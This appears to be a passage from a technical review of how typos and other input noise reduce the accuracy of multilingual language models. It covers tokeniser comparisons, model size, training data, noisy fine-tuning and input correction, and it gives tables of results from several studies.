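In the test, each model completes a simple sentence, such as "The capital of France is", by choosing among Paris, London, Berlin and Rome. Its answer is the option it gives the highest probability, after an adjustment for length. Altıntaş and colleagues wrote 40 such questions in English, choosing ones that most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them by hand, with changes such as keyboard slips, missing letters, scanning errors, dialect and abbreviations. The test has 4,941 items, including extra questions on mathematics and science.

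The next table gives relative drops in accuracy for six of the tokenisers. The last column averages thirteen noise tests, which also include typos such as "doctro", scanning errors and missing spaces:

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Keyboard slips, English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese | All thirteen noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 19% | 22% | 13% | 26% | 11% | 18% |
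| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 22% | 13% | 15% | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 5% | 18% | 15% | 29% | 17% | 18% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 18% | 19% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 24% | 16% | 32% | 25% | 14% | 24% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 15% | 26% | 25% | 42% | 24% | 25% |
| Average of all fourteen | | 18% | 18% | 24% | 26% | 19% | 22% |

ByT5, TokenMonster and Comma had the smallest average drops, and the other eleven tokenisers had drops of 22% to 25%. ByT5's result supports the view that subwords cause part of the loss, especially in Turkish, where it lost 13% from keyboard slips and mBERT's tokeniser lost 32%. But Comma did as well as ByT5 using byte-pair encoding, the subword method that Llama and GPT-4o also use. In English, ByT5's drop from keyboard slips was about average, and on typos such as "doctro" it lost 17%, compared with only 11% for mBERT's tokeniser.

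TokenMonster's result is the most surprising of the three, because its vocabulary was built from English text alone. It had the smallest average drop, 17%, across all the kinds of change in the test, including those that are not noise. ByT5 and Comma each had an average drop of 22%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect TokenMonster does well because it represents the same word more consistently. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster treats them as one.

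TokenMonster and ByT5 also had the lowest clean scores of the fourteen, at 76% and 80%, compared with an average of 84%, so their small drops don't necessarily make them the best choice for noisy text. Comma also had a small drop, but its clean score was average, at 84%.

Noise lowered accuracy by 21% on average in the other four languages and by 15% in English. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that fragmentation does more damage in languages with complicated word forms. The largest loss, however, was 53%, for Chinese written in Latin letters without spaces, which is a change of writing system as well as a spacing error. Without that test, the simple average loss across the remaining tests in the detailed results is about 22% outside English and 16% in English. Keyboard slips did no more harm in Italian than in English, so the difference does not apply to every language.

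### Fragmentation without loss, and loss without fragmentation

Some examples show that a misspelling can lower accuracy without breaking up a word. When the researchers changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the fourteen models got the answer wrong. "Weak" is a common word with its own token, so the problem was that the token had the wrong meaning. Real-word errors like this would cause problems with any tokeniser.

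A misspelling can even be tokenised better than the correct word. In the Turkish for "the number of minutes in 2 hours", Gemma's tokeniser splits the correct word "saatteki" into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which keeps "saat" ("hour") whole. mBERT's tokeniser cannot represent the correct Turkish word "ineğin" ("of the cow") and replaces it with a marker for unknown text, but it can represent the misspelling "inekin".

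The number of tokens per word is also a poor guide to robustness. Across all fourteen tokenisers, Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between such figures and the test results. On clean text, mBERT's tokeniser averages 1.54 tokens per word, Comma's 2.93, TokenMonster's 4.39 and ByT5's 5.79. The researchers observe that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to suffer more from noise, because a single wrong letter can break a familiar token apart. But GPT-2's tokeniser averages 3.19 tokens per word, more than Comma's, and its average drop under noise was 22%.

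The study's clearest tokeniser effect involves decorative letters, such as circled or script ones, rather than typos. XGLM's tokeniser converts these into plain letters before the model reads them. Decorative and similar formatting lowered XGLM's accuracy by 11%, while the other thirteen models lost between 51% and 61%. ByT5 lost 53%, since a decorative letter consists of entirely different bytes from its plain form and ByT5 had presumably seen few of them in training.

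In another test, Altıntaş and colleagues took the trained model with Gemma's tokeniser and changed only how they calculated its answers. They used a published method to convert its token probabilities into byte probabilities. The model's average accuracy drop over all kinds of change shrank from 26% to 17%. Its drop from noise shrank from 25% to 19% outside English but stayed at 16% in English. The conversion also lowered accuracy on clean input from 86% to 65%, so there were fewer correct answers to lose.

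### The same number of tokens or the same text

Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, as is usual for language models, but not on the same amount of text. A ByT5 token is one byte, while an XGLM token is several, so the ByT5 model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the XGLM model on 477. The TokenMonster model was trained on 216 gigabytes and the Comma model on 279. The three tokenisers whose models lost the least accuracy to noise were therefore among the four whose models were trained on the least text.

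The alternative is to give every model the same text, but then some models train for many more steps than others. Altıntaş and colleagues considered that a worse problem, and used it only as a check on four tokenisers. Comma's model needed about 162,000 steps to read the text that Llama's read in 100,000. These are the relative drops from noise under both rules:

| Tokeniser | English, same tokens | English, same text | Other languages, same tokens | Other languages, same text |
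|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 11% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 12% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 | 16% | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 | 16% | 12% | 23% | 22% |

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more than the amount of text, because the overall drops are similar whether the models get the same number of tokens or the same text. However, the ranking of the tokenisers changed. Comma lost least in English and in the other languages with the same number of tokens, but came third in English and second in the other languages with the same text. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two tokenisers that provide most of the evidence that tokenisation causes the loss.

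Chance could explain changes of this size. The researchers trained the Llama version three times from different random starting values, and its drop from noise outside English was 24%, 26% and 29%. Across the fourteen tokenisers, the drop ranged from 18% to 25%. It therefore varied by 5 points between random starts and by 7 points between tokenisers. This comparison also gives the original Llama model a drop of 9% from English noise, although the main results give 15%.

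The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty. ByT5 answered 28 of the 40 clean Turkish questions correctly, so losing one is a relative drop of 3.6%. Altıntaş and colleagues report that many differences between tokenisers are statistically significant, including ByT5's lead over a mid-ranked tokeniser on noise in languages other than English. But their tests compare finished models and do not account for variation between training runs.

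TokSuite is still the best-controlled evidence that the choice of tokeniser matters, but it doesn't show that fragmentation is the reason. Existing tokenisers also differ in vocabulary size, in how they handle spaces and capitals, and in the text used to build their vocabularies. The models complete sentences without fine-tuning, and nobody tested whether the same tokenisers would do best at slot labelling or entity recognition, where every word needs a label.

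### Other models that read characters or bytes

Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested CANINE, a 2021 encoder that reads characters instead of subwords, on slot labelling. They fine-tuned it on English requests in the same way as mBERT and XLM-R, but it did so poorly that they left it out of their main comparison. On clean MultiSNIPS requests, it averaged 40.5% intent accuracy, while XLM-R averaged 92.9%. Its average slot F1 on clean MultiATIS++ was 38.0, against 71.5 for XLM-R.

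Most of CANINE's gaps between clean and noisy scores are small, but where the clean scores are so low this is weak evidence of robustness. In German, Spanish and French, its slot F1 on MultiATIS++ even rose slightly with noise. Its English slot scores are more informative, because there it had learned the task:

| English slot labelling | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANINE, MultiATIS++ | 92.2 | 78.5 | 13.7 |
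| XLM-R, MultiATIS++ | 96.0 | 82.2 | 13.8 |
| CANINE, MultiSNIPS | 89.3 | 87.9 | 1.5 |
| XLM-R, MultiSNIPS | 96.9 | 92.7 | 4.2 |

On flight requests, the gap between clean and noisy scores was the same for CANINE, which reads characters, as for XLM-R. This comparison is doubtful because XLM-R's published noisy scores are inconsistent. If a ten-point error in the English score explains the inconsistency, XLM-R lost about 24 points and CANINE lost much less. On MultiSNIPS, where the scores are consistent, CANINE lost about a third as much as XLM-R. Even so, XLM-R's noisy score was higher than CANINE's clean score, so XLM-R would be the better choice for users who make typos.

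Newer byte-level models are designed to avoid ByT5's slowness. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) group consecutive bytes into patches, so that the largest part of the network runs once per patch instead of once per byte. A small language model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where that prediction is very uncertain. The ending of a long name is easy to guess, so it can fit in a single patch. Pagnoni and colleagues report that their models match Llama 3 for the same amount of training computation and handle noisy input better.

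Altıntaş and colleagues found no such general advantage when they ran the one-billion-parameter version on their test. Noise lowered its accuracy by 6% in English and 23% in the other languages, compared with 8% and 18% for the released Llama 3.2 model of similar size. Bolmo, a byte-level model from December 2025, lost 23% in English at one billion parameters, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models, and 11% at seven billion. These models differ in their training data as well as their input, so the comparison is rough. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that such models still learn from their training data where to divide text, and so may have some of the same weaknesses as subword models. An unexpected letter makes the next byte harder to predict, so a typo could move the boundaries of a patch much as it changes the tokens of a word.

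### Different losses with the same tokeniser

If tokenisation alone decides the loss, models that share a tokeniser should lose about the same amount. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested five sizes of mT5, which all use the same tokeniser. The average gap was 2.47 points for the smallest, 2.95 for the next and 2.27 for the largest. These differences are modest, and the averages include the doubtful WikiANN scores. XLM-R offers a better comparison, since it also uses a SentencePiece tokeniser and had larger gaps than the biggest mT5 on both XNLI and SNIPS.

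Training can make a larger difference than this. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, adding noise to the training text lowered a score for sensitivity to character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Word noise worked as well as character noise, so the model could become less sensitive to misspelled words without being trained on them.

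## The case that training data and model size decide the loss

If a model can become less sensitive to typos while keeping its tokeniser, the accuracy loss must depend partly on what the model has learned. Some researchers think this learning is the main factor. They argue that models are less affected by errors that appeared in their training data, and that larger models trained on more text lose less accuracy because that text contained more errors. If "doctro" often appears in training sentences about hospitals, a model can learn what it means, however the tokeniser splits it.

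Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data is the main reason mT5 had smaller average gaps than the other models they tested. But model size, the amount of ordinary text and deliberate training on errors are different causes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Model size

The five mT5 models are a good test of size because they all had the same pretraining. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, trained every size on about 1 trillion tokens from the same collection of web pages, so a difference in robustness can't come from the amount of text. These are the gaps that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues measured:

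| mT5 size | Average over tasks and languages | XNLI | SNIPS | WikiANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 2.47 | 4.48 | 0.94 | 2.01 |
| 580M | 2.95 | 5.87 | 0.65 | 2.16 |
| 1.2B | 2.76 | 5.48 | 0.52 | 2.06 |
| 3.7B | 2.64 | 5.14 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| 13B | 2.27 | 4.37 | 0.34 | 1.94 |

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues are right to call the largest model the most robust, but wrong to call the smallest the most vulnerable. The smallest has the second-smallest average gap. The 580-million-parameter model has the largest average gap, and the gap shrinks steadily as models grow beyond that size.

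The smallest model also has less accuracy to lose. It scores only 69% on clean XNLI, where guessing would get 33%. A fairer comparison divides the gap by the model's advantage over guessing. English, Spanish and French are the only languages that all nine models in the study support, and over those three the XNLI results are:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Absolute gap | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
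|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 179M | 80.3 | 8.5 | 18.0% |
| XLM-R | 279M | 82.5 | 7.3 | 14.9% |
| mT5 | 300M | 71.7 | 6.0 | 15.7% |
| mT5 | 580M | 82.1 | 7.1 | 14.6% |
| mT5 | 1.2B | 86.1 | 6.2 | 11.8% |
| mT5 | 3.7B | 88.0 | 5.7 | 10.4% |
| BLOOM | 7B | 87.3 | 5.7 | 10.5% |
| Falcon | 7B | 87.7 | 5.6 | 10.2% |
| mT5 | 13B | 88.9 | 4.4 | 8.0% |

Larger models almost always lose a smaller share of their accuracy to noise, even across families with different tokenisers and training data. BLOOM and Falcon also fit this pattern. They rank last in the study's overall averages because of their large gaps in entity recognition, but they lose less than either encoder on inference.

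Fine-tuning differed between models, which could have distorted the comparison. The three smaller mT5 models made six passes through the XNLI training data, while the other six models made two, at a tenth of the learning rate. But the pattern also holds among those six, with losses ranging from 18.0% for mBERT to 8.0% for the largest mT5. This is the best evidence in the study that size helps, though it comes from one task and one kind of noise.

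Much of the improvement is in English. The English XNLI gap fell from 10.20 points in the 580-million-parameter version of mT5 to 5.25 in the 13-billion-parameter version, while the average gap in the other five languages fell only from 5.01 to 4.19.

The evidence from prompted models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that larger Gemma and OLMo models had smaller relative drops than small ones but lost about as many points, while Qwen's relative drops showed no steady trend with size. They also tested three Qwen models on 60 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, in each of five languages. The larger models were more robust but still lost accuracy as typos increased.

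### The amount of ordinary text

To support their explanation, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues list how many tokens of each language were in each model's training data. For English, the figures are 2,733 for mT5, 750 for Falcon, 112 for BLOOM, 4.59 for mBERT and 0.30 for XLM-R. They give no unit, but most make sense as billions of tokens.

The XLM-R figures do not. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, list 55.6 billion tokens of English for XLM-R, with a file size of 300.8 gibibytes, or about 0.30 terabytes. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues appear to have copied the file sizes in place of the token counts, because the other five languages match in the same way:

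| Language | XLM-R in the robustness study | XLM-R file size (GiB) | XLM-R tokens (billions) | mBERT in the robustness study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 300.8 | 55.6 | 4.59 |
| German | 0.07 | 66.6 | 10.3 | 1.56 |
| French | 0.06 | 56.8 | 9.8 | 1.68 |
| Spanish | 0.05 | 53.3 | 9.4 | 1.20 |
| Turkish | 0.02 | 20.9 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Hindi | 0.02 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 0.06 |

With the correction, XLM-R had about twelve times as much English text as mBERT, not a fifteenth as much. The base version of XLM-R has the same width and number of layers as mBERT, so comparing them is a reasonable test of whether more text helps, although their vocabularies also differ.

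More training text seems to help only a little. XLM-R was trained on twelve times as much text as mBERT. In the experiments of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, its average gap was smaller than mBERT's on all three tasks, but by less than half a point each time (6.12 against 6.47 on XNLI, for example). In the zero-shot experiments of Cooper Stickland and colleagues, XLM-R had the smaller gap on three of six measures and the larger on the other three. The extra text made XLM-R more accurate on clean sentences, but not clearly more robust to noise.

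The mT5 figure is misleading for a different reason. It gives the size of the English part of the collection, most of which mT5 never read. Xue and colleagues sampled languages according to

p(L) ∝ |L|^0.3

where |L| is the number of examples in language L. A language with 100 times as many pages as another therefore supplied only about four times as many training examples, which kept English from crowding out the rest. English made up 5.67% of the examples, or roughly 57 billion of the trillion tokens. That is about as much English as XLM-R's collection contains. XLM-R also read about six times as many tokens as mT5 in total, because it went over the same text repeatedly.

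mT5 did read more distinct text than XLM-R in the other five languages, by a factor of about three in German, French and Spanish and about seven in Turkish and Hindi. To see whether this made it more robust, one needs versions of similar size. An encoder-decoder has roughly twice as many parameters as an encoder-only model with an equally large encoder, so the closest match for XLM-R is the mT5 with 580 million parameters. Their average clean scores on XNLI are almost equal, at 79.49 for mT5 and 79.85 for XLM-R, and so are their gaps, at 5.87 and 6.12. On SNIPS, XLM-R has the slightly smaller gap. mT5's clear lead appears only at larger sizes, which suggests that it comes from size rather than from the amount of text.

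The kind of training text could also matter. The XLM-R team selected web pages using a language model trained on Wikipedia, which probably removed many badly spelled pages. The mT5 team filtered pages by language, length, repetition and offensive words, but not by how well they were written. mT5's training data may therefore contain more typos per page. Nobody has counted the typos in either collection, so the claim that models are less affected by errors that appeared in their pretraining data remains largely untested.

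### Instruction tuning and worked examples

Many prompted models go through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Zhao and colleagues compared nine models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the originals. The tuned Gemma models' scores on school mathematics fell from about 48 to 33 when the typo rate rose to 40%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that current tuning favours clean prompts and may leave models underprepared for real input.

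Whether tuned models are more robust depends on the measure, as it does for larger models. Zhao and colleagues used relative drops to argue that larger models are more robust, but drops in points to argue that tuned models are not. If tuned models start with higher scores and lose about the same number of points, their relative drops are smaller too.

Worked examples in the prompt don't seem to help with typos. Zhao and colleagues gave the models zero, one, three or five examples of the task before each question. Gemma and Qwen improved with up to three examples, but the gap between their clean and noisy scores hardly changed. Extra examples didn't improve the score of OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text, and sometimes lowered it. Examples show a model what kind of answer to give, but they do little to help it recognise a misspelled word.

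### Pretraining on pairs of sentences

Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested the effect of exposure to errors more directly. They continued pretraining XLM-R on about 46 million sentences from pairs in which one sentence is a corrected version of the other. They call the method Robust Contrastive Pretraining.

Most pairs came from Wikipedia's edit history. The rest came from Lang8, a collection of sentences by language learners with rewrites by native speakers. One learner wrote "I'm getting to feel better", and a native speaker changed "getting" to "starting". The pairs contain whole sentences with all their changes, including some rephrasing, while the team put only single-word errors in its test sets. They cover eight languages unevenly, with 13.2 million sentences in German and about 100,000 in Hindi.

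Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_contrastive + L_MLM-noisy + L_MLM-original

MLM stands for masked language modelling, the fill-in-the-gap task that XLM-R was originally trained on. The program hides 15% of the tokens in each sentence, and the model has to predict them. L_MLM-original measures the model's errors on the corrected sentences, and training on it keeps the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. L_MLM-noisy measures the model's errors on the uncorrected sentences. To fill the gap in a made-up sentence such as "Wich flights leave ___ noon?", the model has to use context that includes a misspelling.

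The contrastive loss trains the model to give both versions of a sentence similar vectors. The program averages the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence to get a single vector e. For a sentence i and its other version j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(eᵢ, eₖ) / τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum covers every sentence k in the batch except i, so it includes the partner j and all the unrelated sentences. The researchers choose the temperature τ, and a lower value makes differences in similarity count for more. The paper's formula omits τ from the numerator, presumably by mistake.

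The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from the batch. Suppose τ is 1, a misspelled sentence has a similarity of 0.5 to its corrected version, and its similarities to two unrelated sentences are 0.1 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.41 and the loss 0.88. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.51 and the loss falls to 0.67. Without the unrelated sentences in the denominator, the model could minimize the loss by giving every sentence the same vector. The full contrastive loss adds ℓ(c, n) and ℓ(n, c) for each pair, so the model has to match the corrected sentence c to the noisy sentence n, and n to c.

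To find out how much the contrastive loss contributes, Cooper Stickland and colleagues trained another model with only the two masked-word losses. They also tried noise-augmented training, adding typos, capital letters, abbreviations and other changes to the English requests used for fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on the noisy test sets:

| Measure | XLM-R | Masked-word losses only | All three losses | English noise in fine-tuning | All three losses and English noise |
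|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiATIS++ intents | 89.65 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 91.26 | 94.57 |
| MultiATIS++ slots | 62.30 | 67.47 | 67.45 | 74.62 | 80.68 |
| MultiSNIPS intents | 90.46 | 93.98 | 93.79 | 91.60 | 94.53 |
| MultiSNIPS slots | 61.63 | 66.67 | 67.69 | 66.44 | 70.20 |
| WikiANN entities | 69.48 | 72.32 | 72.37 | not tested | not tested |
| XNLI | 74.38 | 74.83 | 75.06 | not tested | not tested |

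The contrastive loss that gives the method its name contributes very little. The masked-word losses alone raised the six scores by an average of 3.4 points. Adding the contrastive loss raised them by another 0.3, though it slightly lowered the score on two measures. One reason may be that each processor handled only eight sentences at a time. If the program drew the unrelated sentences from those eight, picking the right partner was probably too easy to teach the model much.

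The largest gain, 18.4 points on MultiATIS++ slots, also reflects two changes. English noise in fine-tuning alone produced a gain of 12.3 points, and the new pretraining alone produced 5.2.

### Better on noisy text or better on all text

The improved models did better on clean text too. The next table compares XLM-R with the best model for each measure, which includes English noise in fine-tuning for the two sets of requests:

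| Measure | Gain on noisy text | Gain on clean text | Gap before | Gap after | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiATIS++ intents | 4.92 | 4.64 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| MultiATIS++ slots | 18.38 | 12.62 | 9.15 | 3.39 | 5.76 |
| MultiSNIPS intents | 4.07 | 2.73 | 2.47 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| MultiSNIPS slots | 8.57 | 6.38 | 6.38 | 4.19 | 2.19 |
| WikiANN entities | 2.89 | 2.20 | 4.66 | 3.97 | 0.69 |
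| XNLI | 0.68 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 1.69 | 0.62 |

Cooper Stickland and colleagues state that the XNLI gap narrowed by 0.9 points, but the difference calculated from their scores is 0.62 points. The narrowing for MultiATIS++ slots is also uncertain, because the noisy XLM-R average is two points higher in their detailed results. Based on the higher average, the gap narrowed by about 3.8 points.

On five of the six measures, at least two-thirds of the gain on noisy text also appears on clean text. The team concludes that the method mostly improves the model's representations in general. The slot-labelling errors support this. XLM-R often tags a word that belongs to no slot. For example, it labelled "uber", a misspelling of German "über" ("via"), as an airline code. Across German, Spanish, French and Hindi, it made 1,264 such errors on clean flight requests and 1,757 on noisy ones. The best model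 made 327 and 381. Most of the errors that disappeared were not caused by noise, but the number that noise added also fell, from 493 to 54.

The Hindi results count against the idea that models resist only errors that appeared in their training data. Hindi had the largest gains, though it supplied just 0.2% of the sentences in the new pretraining. XLM-R had done worst in Hindi and so had the most room to improve there. But the new pretraining included so few Hindi pairs that the improvement probably came largely from better transfer between languages.

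The experiment did not include a model given the same extra pretraining on corrected sentences only, so it cannot settle how much the errors mattered. Such a model might also have improved, because the extra training covered only eight languages, whereas XLM-R was originally trained on a hundred. Conneau and colleagues found that average XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7% when they trained a model of fixed size on 100 languages instead of seven. Further training on a few languages could reverse part of that drop even if the text contained no typos.

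### Adding errors to the fine-tuning data

The clearest evidence that exposure to errors reduces the loss comes from an earlier English study by three of the same researchers. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, gave BERT simulated misspellings during extra pretraining, during fine-tuning, or both. They then tested it on requests in which 15% of the words had misspellings that people had really made. The slot-labelling results were:

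| Misspellings added in | ATIS clean | ATIS noisy | Gap | SNIPS clean | SNIPS noisy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither stage | 95.6 | 86.5 | 9.1 | 96.3 | 91.2 | 5.1 |
| pretraining | 95.6 | 86.8 | 8.8 | 96.6 | 91.9 | 4.7 |
| fine-tuning | 95.5 | 94.6 | 0.9 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| both stages | 95.5 | 94.5 | 1.0 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 0.9 |

Adding misspellings to the fine-tuning data removed about nine-tenths of the gap on ATIS and nearly four-fifths on SNIPS, and barely lowered performance on clean text. The tokeniser, model size and original pretraining stayed the same. Adding misspellings to the pretraining text made little difference, but the comparison was uneven because the misspelling rate was 20% in the fine-tuning data and only 5% in the pretraining text, and the extra pretraining lasted just 9,500 steps.

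BERT's tokeniser splits "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and BERT's intent accuracy on SNIPS requests in capitals was only 23.3%. It rose to 98.7% after Sengupta and colleagues put half of the training words in capitals. The tokeniser still split the words, but BERT had learned to interpret the pieces. Training on misspellings raised accuracy on the requests in capitals only to 24.6%. A model may therefore need training on the particular kind of noise it will receive.

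Training on one kind of noise can also help with another. Training on abbreviations raised slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests from 86.5 to 90.0. In one experiment, training on correctly spelled words helped even more. Sengupta and colleagues sometimes split these words in unusual places, such as "fly" into "f" and "ly", so that BERT would see the same word in different pieces. This raised the score on misspelled ATIS requests to 92.7, but it lowered the average score on clean requests from 94.5 to 92.8 and added only one point on misspelled SNIPS requests. The ATIS result reconciles the two explanations, since broken-up words cause part of the loss and training can teach a model to handle them.

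### Noisy training of BLOOM

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tried noisy training on BLOOM, which had the largest gap in entity recognition. They replaced the WikiANN training data with a noisy version, so BLOOM no longer trained on the clean one. The gap between clean and noisy F1 narrowed in all three languages they tested. The table splits each narrowing into the rise in the noisy score and the fall in the clean score:

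| Language | Gap, clean training | Gap, noisy training | Narrowing | From a higher noisy score | From a lower clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.12 | 3.36 | 2.76 | 0.53 | 2.23 |
| Spanish | 9.64 | 4.92 | 4.72 | 2.74 | 1.98 |
| French | 9.18 | 5.33 | 3.85 | 1.63 | 2.22 |

In English, about four-fifths of the narrowing came from lower scores on clean text. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these lower scores explain part of the result, but their table of improvements lists only the narrowing.

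In English, noisy training raises the score by 0.53 points on noisy sentences and lowers it by 2.23 on clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than about 81% of the input resembles the noisy test set. The threshold is about 58% in French and 42% in Spanish. BERT's clean scores barely fell in the study by Sengupta and colleagues, who kept the clean requests and added misspelled copies. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues might have avoided much of the drop on clean sentences in the same way. BLOOM had learned the English task poorly, with a clean F1 of only 45.68 before any noise, so the result may not apply to a well-trained model.

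### Correcting the input first

A company can also leave the model as it is and correct the text before the model reads it. Náplava and colleagues did this with a separate neural network trained to correct sentences, and compared the results with those from training the model on KaziText's simulated errors. Both methods did much better than an ordinary model once the text had as many errors as the writers in their collections made.

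Correcting the input first gave higher scores in grammatical tagging and entity recognition, while training on noisy text worked better for translation. Náplava and colleagues had predicted this. With little labelled data, a model can go through the examples only a few times before it starts to memorise them, so it can't learn both the task and how to read misspelled words. A corrector has already learned about errors from other data. With plenty of data and a large model, learning both together should work better, because a separate corrector sometimes changes words that were right.

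The Czech sentences that users had typed into a translation service show how far an automatic corrector can fall short:

| Translation system | BLEU on the original sentences | BLEU after people corrected them |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| trained on noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| ordinary, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Human correction raised the ordinary system's score by 7.6 points, but automatic correction raised it by only 0.8. The automatic corrector also lowered the score by half a point on sentences that people had already corrected, presumably because it changed some correct words. Its advantage in tagging and entity recognition may also be smaller on real text, because Náplava and colleagues tested it for those tasks on KaziText's errors, which follow the statistics of corrected writing similar to the text such correctors learn from.

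### Why different methods work best

Differences in what each model could learn from explain most of the apparent disagreement between these results. Sengupta and colleagues found that adding noise worked best during fine-tuning, noisy pretraining helped considerably in the multilingual study, and Náplava and colleagues preferred a corrector for small labelled datasets.

Sengupta and colleagues used labelled English requests for both training and testing, so they could fine-tune BERT on misspelled versions of words that would appear in the test, with the correct slot labels attached. This is especially easy with ATIS, because its requests use only 430 different words outside the slots, and most of the test's misspellings were in those words. A few thousand corrupted requests cover many of their likely misspellings. Náplava and colleagues tested tagging on general text with a far larger vocabulary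 and a wider range of errors, so their noisy training examples would have covered much less of what appeared in the test. They also kept the number of training steps the same when they added noise. Sengupta and colleagues did not test a corrector, so their results don't show that noisy fine-tuning would beat one.

In zero-shot transfer from English, the model can learn from misspelled Spanish or Hindi words only during pretraining, which needs no labels. This probably explains why noisy pretraining raised intent accuracy on MultiATIS++ by about 4.2 points, while English noise in fine-tuning raised it by about 1.6. For slots, noise in fine-tuning helped more on MultiATIS++, and the two methods were about equal on MultiSNIPS. A slot labeller trained on English examples with odd-looking words outside the slots may learn to leave such words outside the slots in any language.

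In the multilingual study, using both methods gave the best score on all four measures for which the team tried it. In the English study, adding noisy pretraining to noisy fine-tuning gave almost no further improvement, because fine-tuning had already removed most of the gap. The evidence supports using both for a multilingual assistant with labelled data only in English. A team with labelled examples in every language it serves could start with noisy copies of those examples, which take much less compute than more pretraining, and compare the result with a corrector on its own users' text.

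## Which tasks lose most

Researchers also disagree about which tasks lose most to noise. Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that their models lost about 2 points on sentence-level tasks and 6.6 on token-level tasks. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, however, found that natural language inference, a sentence-level task, lost more than entity recognition. Zhao and colleagues found inference more robust than tasks that require reasoning or writing text.

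These are the averages from the first study, which fine-tuned both models on English only:

| Task | XLM-R clean | XLM-R noisy | Gap | mBERT clean | mBERT noisy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, MultiATIS++ | 90.68 | 89.65 | 1.03 | 86.29 | 85.42 | 0.87 |
| Intents, MultiSNIPS | 92.93 | 90.46 | 2.47 | 78.65 | 75.35 | 3.30 |
| Inference, XNLI | 76.69 | 74.38 | 2.31 | 70.82 | 68.44 | 2.38 |
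| Slots, MultiATIS++ | 71.45 | 62.30 | 9.15 | 64.95 | 55.17 | 9.78 |
| Slots, MultiSNIPS | 68.01 | 61.63 | 6.38 | 59.05 | 53.71 | 5.34 |
| Entities, WikiANN | 74.14 | 69.48 | 4.66 | 73.92 | 69.38 | 4.54 |

The smallest token-level gap (4.54 points) is larger than the largest sentence-level gap (3.30 points). The study's results by language give higher noisy scores for MultiATIS++. Using those scores would reduce the average token-level gap to about 6.0 points but would not change the order.

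The second study gives a different order. These are its average gaps, with the five mT5 models combined:

| Model | Inference (XNLI) | Entities (WikiANN) | Intents (SNIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 6.47 | 3.87 | 0.72 |
| XLM-R | 6.12 | 3.43 | 0.54 |
| mT5, average of five sizes | 5.07 | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| Falcon-7B | 5.70 | 4.69 | 0.62 |
| BLOOM-7B | 5.38 | 8.32 | 0.59 |
| Average of all nine models | 5.45 | 3.45 | 0.58 |

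Intent classification has the smallest gap for every model, although ranking the tasks by error ratio would give a different order. BLOOM is the only model that lost more on entity recognition than on inference. Zhao and colleagues did not test a token-level task, so their results can't show whether taggers lose more than classifiers.

### Why a misspelled word costs a tagger more

Cooper Stickland and colleagues suggest that a classifier can ignore a damaged word, whereas a tagger has to label every word. Strict scoring adds to the tagger's loss. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), a competition in multilingual entity recognition, counted an entity as correct only if its boundaries and type both matched the reference, so a tagger that found only half of a name got no credit for it.

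Take a made-up flight request in which the user types "son diego" for "san diego":

| Word | flights | from | son | diego | to | boston | on | monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | O | O | B-from | I-from | O | B-to | O | B-day |
| Tagger's answer | O | O | O | B-from | O | B-to | O | B-day |

The intent is still *flight*, and "flights", "from" and "to" all point to it, so a classifier would probably get it right. The tagger gets six of the eight tags right but only two of the three slots. It also predicts three slots, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

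Other mistakes on this request would cost less:

| What the tagger does | Slots predicted | Slots correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds only "diego" as the departure city | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
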